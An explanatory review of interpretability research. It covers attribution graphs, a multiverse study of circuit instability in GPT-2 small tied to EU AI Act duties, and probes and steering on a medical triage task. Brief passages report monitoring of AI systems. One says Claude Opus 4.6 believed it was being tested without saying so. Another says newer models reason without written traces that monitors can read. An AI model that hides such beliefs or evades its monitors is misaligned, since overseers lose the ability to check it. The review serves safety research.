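To find out how often the replacement could do the model's job unaided, Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error nodes and let the attention heads work normally. On the research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded easy cases as well as the model's mistakes. The result doesn't carry over to Haiku, whose replacement was less accurate:

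| Model | Features in the replacement | Average features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The reconstruction error of 21.7% measures how far the reconstructed activity is from Haiku's real activity. A small part of that activity can decide an answer, so the method doesn't necessarily explain 78.3% of Haiku's behaviour.

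Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neither paper comes closer to giving a success rate for the whole method, but this figure is the researchers' own judgement, which they said was hard to quantify. Their published examples are successful cases, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

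The part missing from a graph can include the step that explains the answer. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature active after the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

Another prompt, written in scrambled capital letters, was a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be part of an explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. When Haiku makes something up about a familiar name, it does so partly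 because these features are inactive.

Broader tests of the connections gave mixed results. The calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1), but the discrepancies grew with each layer after that. A single connection in a graph is therefore a reasonable guess about the original model, but a long chain of connections is much less certain.

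This makes circuit tracing less useful for safety checks. Lindsey and colleagues warned that it could easily miss the computation that matters, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Later versions of the method

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) soon addressed the problem with attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added the results to the graphs. How much a head attends from one position to another depends on what the model represents at both, so it is natural to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that this approach multiplies the number of things to examine.

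Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing open models, making the method available outside the company. Hanna and colleagues describe this software, which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Users can also trace circuits on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions there.

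*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automated the grouping of features, which the Anthropic team had done by hand. Its method first keeps the smallest set of features that carries 95% of the influence, typically cutting 600 to 5,000 features down to 200 to 700. The paper uses Neuronpedia's versions of the completeness and replacement scores, which count only grouped features as explained. These scores aren't comparable to Anthropic's scores of the same names, which are for unpruned graphs.

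*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* extended the graphs from single tokens to whole turns of a conversation. In tests on 300 conversations, features trained for this purpose did better than single-token features averaged over each turn afterwards. But the model that learned them was slightly worse at reconstructing single tokens, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a better graph.

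Researchers also disagree about whether they need a replacement at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a network's own neurons are readable and that the field misread the evidence for unrelated concepts sharing neurons. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were. Cammarata also reports understanding most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

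If this holds up, researchers could trace the original computation directly, without reconstruction error. The Anthropic results are evidence against this, since both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on Ameisen and colleagues' measures of readability and graph quality. But those tests used the neurons of two models and automated ratings from 2025, so they don't settle the question for newer models. Steerling's developers avoided the problem by building their language model from named concepts, so that it would be readable from the start.

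### From complete explanation to monitoring

In April 2025, a month after the circuit-tracing papers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his statement that people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted something like a brain scan that could check a new model for tendencies such as deception or seeking power.

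*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a change in the team's direction. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

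The team has therefore moved away from complete explanation, but not necessarily from Amodei's goal, because a monitor can detect a problem without explaining everything else the model does. The new approach does give up, at least for now, on showing that nothing important remains unexplained. A score for introspectability would need some way to estimate how much remains unexplained.

Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly practical. Safety researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI on real people and systems, and needs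 to know what the model was representing when it acted.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words. One of them, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses the average response of later activity to small changes at a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into clusters and largely ignored those that gave poor readings, which made the lens more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, a tool like this might list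 "Texas" at a middle layer, but it wouldn't show which features put it there or what the model used it for.

Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn a snapshot of the model's activity into text, and the second learns to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Unlike experiments on self-report, this method gives the first copy the activity as input.

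The researchers used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using the comparison methods.

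An accurate reconstruction shows that the text preserves information about the activity, so reconstruction accuracy is another partial measure of introspectability. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could include a false statement and still help the second copy rebuild the activity. Each description also covers only one point in the computation and doesn't trace how that point led to the answer. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools that translate activity into text as the basis for monitoring models in use, though these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

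## A test of whether two auditors would name the same parts

People who rely on an audit assume that another competent auditor would have reached the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this assumption for circuits by analysing one behaviour of one model thousands of times. Mahale used the same software throughout, changed only settings that an analyst could reasonably defend, and counted how often the conclusion changed. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. Before the main runs, Mahale committed the plan and the pass marks to a public repository and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

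### The task

The model is GPT-2 small, and the task is to complete the Mary-and-John sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

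The task can be done in three steps: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads for each step. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then steer the name movers' attention away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including supporting heads such as the backups and two heads that push against the right answer. The circuit failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests, but it has become a standard test case, so analysts are more likely to agree on its parts than on those of a behaviour nobody has studied.

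Wang and colleagues worked largely by hand. Mahale's software scores each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections automatically, using attribution patching or integrated gradients, and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.

### Seven choices an analyst has to make

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared how published circuit studies had removed parts of their models and found that no two had done it in exactly the same way. Mahale used the software Miller et al. released and took every setting from a published implementation.

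| Choice | Options | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | Which quantity to use when scoring connections |
| Ablation | 7 | What to put in place of a removed connection's activity |
| Altered prompts | 4 | Which sentences supply the replacement activity |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to judge the finished circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | How well the circuit must do on that metric |
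| Prompt variant | 2 | Which version of the test sentences to use |
| Random seed | 5 | Which sentences to sample |

Two of the ablation methods don't use altered prompts, so the full grid has 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. A software error made one of the seven objectives crash every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

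Comprehensiveness, a metric based on how much the output worsens when the circuit is removed, lost 0.3% of its specifications, while sufficiency, which is based on how well the circuit performs alone, lost 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Mahale cares about agreement because of the EU AI Act, which sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 11* requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before putting such a system on the market, and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV* requires the documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The documentation must also assess the human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help organisations using the system interpret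 its outputs.

The Act also places a separate duty on those organisations, which it calls deployers. Under the Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by certain AI-based decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

These duties start at different times. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the documentation duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The right to an explanation was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how far anyone can use that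 right before December 2027.

None of these provisions mentions circuits, layers or components. A provider might satisfy them with design documents and a plain description of what the system does, even if the circuits are unstable. Unstable circuits become a problem when a provider offers one as evidence for a claim in its documentation. A rejected job applicant would learn little from being told that the decision arose in the early layers.

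### Turning a circuit into a statement

Two circuits can differ in detail and still support the same statement in a document. Mahale therefore compared statements as well as circuits, using a fixed rule, the claim map, to turn each circuit into a statement. The map is ordinary published code rather than a language model, which might have described the same circuit differently each time. Nobody could then have distinguished differences in wording from differences between the circuits.

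The main version of the map is for the person overseeing the system. It records whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involves. This gives nine possible statements, one of which would be, in plain words, "This behaviour depends mainly on a small number of components in the late layers." A coarser version gives only the layers, and a finer one adds the part of the input that matters most. Mahale built a second set of statements, which start with the input, for people affected by a decision.

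No regulator has asked for statements in this form, and Mahale describes the map as the choice in the paper most open to attack. The cut-offs between sparse, moderate and distributed make little difference, though. The main result stayed between 70% and 77% under nine alternatives, including halving and doubling the cut-offs. Leaving size out of the statement lowered it to 57%.

### The flip rate and the filability criterion

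The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n × (n − 1) over all statements) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that produce a given statement, and N is the total number of specifications. Suppose there are ten specifications, of which five produce one statement, three produce a second and two produce a third. The sum of n × (n − 1) is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, and N × (N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.689. Counting pairs gives the same rate, since 31 of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

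The modal share is the proportion of analyses that support the most common statement, which is 0.5 in this example. Mahale calls a claim "filable" if:

modal share ≥ 1 − tolerance

The plan's loosest tolerance, 20%, requires at least 80% of the analyses to agree, and well under 80% of the ten do.

A claim can be filable and still flip often. If 80% of a large set of analyses support one statement and 20% support another, the claim is filable at the loosest tolerance, but two analyses picked at random disagree 32% of the time. That flip rate is above the 20% threshold Mahale used for calling claims unstable.

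Passing is also no evidence that a claim is true, since every analysis could share the same mistake. Vague claims pass easily, because every specification would support a statement such as "GPT-2 small uses some of its components to complete the sentence". Mahale wants providers to list every defensible setting with a citation, publish their claim map, and report the modal share, the flip rate and the discarded results. That would make the test harder to game, but providers would still write the list themselves and could leave out settings that give unwelcome results.

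### How often the statements changed

The flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. With nine equally common statements it would have been about 89%, so the statements were not far from evenly spread. The most common statement had a 41.1% share.

| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
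| Middle layers, any size | 8.5% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Early layers, moderate | 0.5% |

The two most common statements place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model. Simpler statements did better but still fell short of the 80% threshold. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible versions, and the more common version reached 72.9%.

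The circuits overlapped even less than the statements did. Mahale measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair overlapped by 4%. The average was about 14%, roughly 45 times what chance would give for circuits of typical size, but chance overlap is tiny with 32,491 connections to choose from.

An obvious remedy is for a standards body to fix one of the seven choices for everyone. Mahale calculated the flip rate that would remain:

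| Choice fixed for everyone | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Standardising the metric helps most, but more than half of all pairs still disagree. A standards body that looked only at the circuits could easily standardise the wrong thing, because the combination of ablation and altered prompts accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) and the metric for less than 1%.

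The 73.2% does not estimate how often two real auditors would disagree, because the grid gives every option equal weight, while real analysts probably cluster around a few popular defaults. The uneven losses then shifted those weights. Mahale calls the figure a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible methods, but adding a method could also lower the rate if its circuits mostly supported the leading statement.

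The study also covers only one task on one small model. Mahale has planned a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. Larger models have more layers and components for auditors to disagree about, and nobody knows in which direction that would change the result.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is almost a third of the model. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because no other statement for large circuits appears often enough in the published counts to cover them all. That statement was the most common overall, and these circuits account for 87% of its cases. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", comes from small circuits by definition.

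This makes the contradiction between early and late less stark. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the name movers do the last step, in the final layers. An analyst who keeps ten connections may capture little more than that step, while one who keeps 10,000 captures much of what leads up to it. The two could be describing different amounts of the same process, but someone who read only one of their statements couldn't tell.

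Mahale controlled for size by removing it from the statement, leaving only the layers, and comparing only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which is still above the 20% threshold. Size therefore explains most of the headline figure, and fixing it lowers the rate more than fixing any of the seven choices.

The controlled flip rate averages 27.1%, but it differs sharply between large and small circuits. The next table uses the statements that include size, for which the average is almost the same, 27.5%. It also shows circuits made of randomly chosen connections.

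| Connections in circuit | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The controlled rate would be about 45% without the two largest circuit sizes, where nothing flips. The disagreement is worst for circuits small enough for an auditor to read.

The discovered circuits flipped less often than random circuits of the same size, 27.5% against 42.3% on average, so the software does better than chance. But this advantage held only for circuits of up to 200 connections. A random set of 1,000 connections touches every component in the model and always yields the same statement, so random circuits of that size look perfectly stable but give an auditor no useful information.

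### Could different circuits do the same computation?

Two analysts could name different parts for the same behaviour and both be right, if several circuits explain it equally well. In that case, a high flip rate shows only that the analysts picked different circuits.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives evidence for this possibility. The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed control group. They then searched for circuits three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Different bands produced different circuits, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences could easily suggest that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

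Further tests did not support that. Connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the copying. To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small models to follow two different rules. Six of these models demonstrably used different parts for each rule, and the methods found the difference in all six.

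Mahale's reply is that the GPT-2 circuits do not behave alike. If they were interchangeable, they should get the same sentences right and the same sentences wrong. Two circuits gave matching verdicts on 60.3% of sentences on average, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 80% of sentences would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Agreement of 68% would give a kappa of 0, and agreement of 84% would give 0.5. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which sentences one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right.

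This answers the objection only in part. The smallest circuits, which have ten connections, were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as picking between the two names at random, and they make up a third of all the circuits that produced a claim. Circuits that answer at random will not agree beyond chance, so their low kappa shows that they fail at the task, not that they do it in different ways. The larger circuits are better evidence, because they were right up to 95% of the time and still made their mistakes on different sentences.

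The two studies also differ in that the Pythia researchers varied only the input tokens, while Mahale varied the method as well. Circuits could easily be interchangeable in the Pythia study but not in Mahale's. Comparing only the GPT-2 circuits that do the task well would be a fairer test of the objection.

### When many explanations fit perfectly

Better software might reduce the disagreement, but in some networks the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

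There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately and accept either. These methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, so an explanation has to specify which steps the network uses and where.

Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect matches in total. Each match passed a causal test, in which changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing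 the corresponding activity in the network.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once lowered the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are very different from these networks, and nobody can enumerate their circuits, so these results may not hold for them. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

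Whether it matters that two auditors name different parts depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that makes this possible, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who documents particular parts as the source of a behaviour is making a stronger claim, and needs some reason to prefer those parts to the alternatives.

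It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement on GPT-2 has this cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes non-identifiability, where several explanations would remain even with unlimited data, from instability, where results change with the sample or the settings. Instability might come from non-identifiability or from noise that better methods could remove. Many of Mahale's circuits do the task badly, so they can't all be equally perfect explanations.

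The same paper shows that instability also occurs beyond GPT-2 small. The researchers kept the settings fixed and drew 100 new samples from the same data, for three tasks and three models, including two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, and the Llama circuits varied more than GPT-2's. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap exceeds 0.8. Changing the settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, one method's circuit for the Mary-and-John task had an overlap of 0.07 with the most typical circuit. These figures compare circuits rather than statements, so we can't use them to infer Mahale's flip rate for Llama.

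### Unstated assumptions

Even when analysts agree on a circuit, they need further assumptions to conclude that it causes the behaviour. If replacing an attention head's activity changes the answer, the head may normally carry the information, or the replacement may have activated a route that the model doesn't normally use. The size of the effect can't show which happened.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten well-known interpretability papers stated such assumptions. None had a section for them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a test score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so to some extent. The other two, both critiques of interpretability methods, clearly separated the test score from the causal claim.

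One person coded the papers, which were chosen deliberately rather than at random, so these counts can't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu added an audit of 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated section. But those coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would be unlikely to reveal a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26.

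A paper without such a section can also look less careful than it was. Wang and colleagues' paper, one of the ten, has no such section, but they tested whether their circuit included everything the model used for the task and reported the backup heads that made this hard to establish.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what supports it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions, test them or say what evidence would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Economists already work this way. They still disagree about causes, but critics can see which assumption to challenge.

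### Shared guidelines for auditors

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right, and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a paper, and could revise them at any time. Guidelines would be based on what proved useful there, and auditors could eventually apply them. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that it could flag every claim that relies on an experiment that failed to replicate. Lan and colleagues cite biology, where an agreed minimum of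 reported detail made gene-expression experiments comparable. They want the rules for interpretability to be minimal and open to change, and warn against trusting an auditing system before people have tested it in practice.

One of their sample guidelines is that analysts who use patching should try several sets of altered prompts and report how the results vary. Mahale's figures especially support reporting the variation, which would at least show that the statement depended on the settings. Making everyone use the same altered prompts would lower the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.9%.

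## A clinical test where the cause was visible but the error stayed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding the source of a language model's errors helps correct them. The model's task was medical triage, spotting patients who need urgent help. A simple classifier could identify the dangerous cases almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, but the model's own answers missed more than half of them. The researchers tried four ways of correcting these misses by intervening on the model's internals, and the best fixed about a quarter.

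### The triage task

The researchers gave each model 400 patient messages or notes. The model had to flag any hazard in each one and recommend an action, such as calling an ambulance or contacting a doctor.

A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose in a child. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the correct label for every case. The models answered in free text, and a program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "urgent care". An answer without any of these phrases counted as "no hazard".

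Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose open model from 2024, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, the model built from named concepts, detected 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

### How the 53-point gap arises

To find out whether Qwen's internal activity contained information about hazards, Basu and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of its 28 layers:

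probability of hazard = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the layer's activity averaged over the whole prompt, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b to the physicians' labels. The researchers tested each probe on cases they had left out of its training.

The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Qwen's answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The researchers call the difference between the two figures, 53 percentage points, the knowledge-action gap.

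This subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, while the detection rate also depends on the model's threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a model ranks all 144 hazards above every harmless case but raises the alarm only for the top 65. Its AUROC is 1 and its detection rate is 0.45, so it has a gap of 55 points even though its only fault is a high threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The layer-23 probe classified 96% of cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct in 70%, a gap of 26 points.

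The keyword search also made Qwen look worse than it was, because it missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the detection rate to 73%, which cut the gap from 53 points to 25.

The probe may also have scored well partly by recognising the type of text. Physicians wrote 92% of the hazards, while 73% of the harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Probes reached 0.96 even at the first layer, which suggests that wording alone was enough to separate many of the cases. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen identified the danger and then failed to act on it. If introspectability were scored with probes, Qwen would rate as almost fully readable on this task, and the score would not account for its answers.

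### Four attempts at correction

All four methods change a model's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The table shows the main results, with random changes for comparison. The Steerling rows cover only the cases written by a physician.

| Change | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
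| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features, both strengths | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
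| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling, the researchers overrode the 20 concepts most relevant to each case. This broke more answers than it fixed, and overriding random concepts did about as well. The chosen concepts were hardly more active in detected hazards than in missed ones (0.053 against 0.051), so there was little difference for the intervention to use.

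For the second method, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They held the top 20 at their average level for detected hazards, then at twice that level. Neither setting corrected or introduced any errors. I don't think this is strong evidence against feature steering in general, because they trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases. Random features also had no effect, which is odd because the method replaces the layer's activity with an imperfect reconstruction, and that would normally change at least a few answers. The intervention may not have worked as intended.

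The third method began with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into token scores as if it were the last layer. Words such as "ambulance" never came near the top. But detected and missed hazards differed most at layer 22, so the researchers pushed the activity there towards that of detected hazards:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction from missed to detected hazards

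The paper calls this activation patching, although it adds a direction instead of copying activity from another prompt. The fourth method, the truthfulness separator vector, uses the same formula one layer later. The two methods are so alike that their similar results aren't independent evidence.

At strength 10, the separator vector gave a net gain of 15 detected hazards but left 76% of the misses uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the vector had a net gain of 10 while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the vector probably does carry useful information. But they calculated the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which may overstate the benefit. The counts also leave out harmless cases, so a vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone would also show a net gain.

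### Do later layers undo the change?

Basu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder changes had no effect because later layers compensated for them. Information in the residual stream can bypass any one layer, and later layers can overwrite what an earlier one added. They inferred this from the lack of effect but didn't test it. They could have tracked the change through later layers to see whether it faded, or changed several layers at once, which they propose for future work.

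Other studies make compensation plausible. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models sometimes corrected themselves mid-answer while steering was still active, and the largest model did so most. The clinical results loosely fit this pattern, since changes at layers 22 and 23 left fewer layers to compensate than the change at layer 14, but the methods also differed in kind and strength.

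Another possibility is that the probe found information that the model doesn't use. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) discusses a similar objection, that a probe may capture only part of what governs a model's actions. It replies that the model is still failing to use information it has, and that the same gap appears when models state their beliefs in words, without a probe. This is evidence that the gap exists, but it doesn't identify what an engineer should change.

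Similar problems appear outside medicine. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that a model's activity showed how settled it was on an action, but editing that activity didn't reliably change its behaviour. Inserting a single suggestion into its written reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found that changing features that help predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions had a large effect on its scores, but didn't correct mistakes more reliably than changing other features.

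Basu and colleagues say the gap may be fundamental to models that write one token at a time. Two small models and one task aren't enough to establish that, and the study didn't test retraining. Counterexamples include Shah and colleagues' successful edits to image and text models. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite another in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a knee X-ray model that made better predictions after experts corrected its internal concepts. A probe can also be useful without changing the model, for example by flagging risky cases for a person to review.

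### Locating, changing and certifying

Policy arguments that use the clinical gap can easily treat three separate demands as one. Locating a cause means finding the part of the computation that produces an error. Changing it predictably means altering that part and getting the intended result, including on new inputs. Certifying the change means showing that it broke nothing else.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses refusal to show the limits of each kind of evidence. If activity at a layer predicts refusals, the layer contains information about refusal but may not compute it. If altering that activity causes refusals, the change works under the tested conditions but may fail on new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. By this standard, the clinical probe found information about hazards but didn't fully locate the cause of the errors, because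 it didn't identify the step where the answers went wrong.

A change can be predictable and still be hard to certify. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery of the user. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three ability tests within a set budget. Raj then froze the settings and tried them on new questions. The size of the effects carried over very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But the share of settings that still had the intended effect and stayed within budget was much lower:

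| Allowed loss of accuracy | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

Some failures at the 1-point budget may be due to chance. To pass, even the lower end of the 95% interval had to stay within budget, which is hard to achieve with at most 1,500 questions per test. Some settings that passed all three tests still damaged abilities the tests didn't measure.

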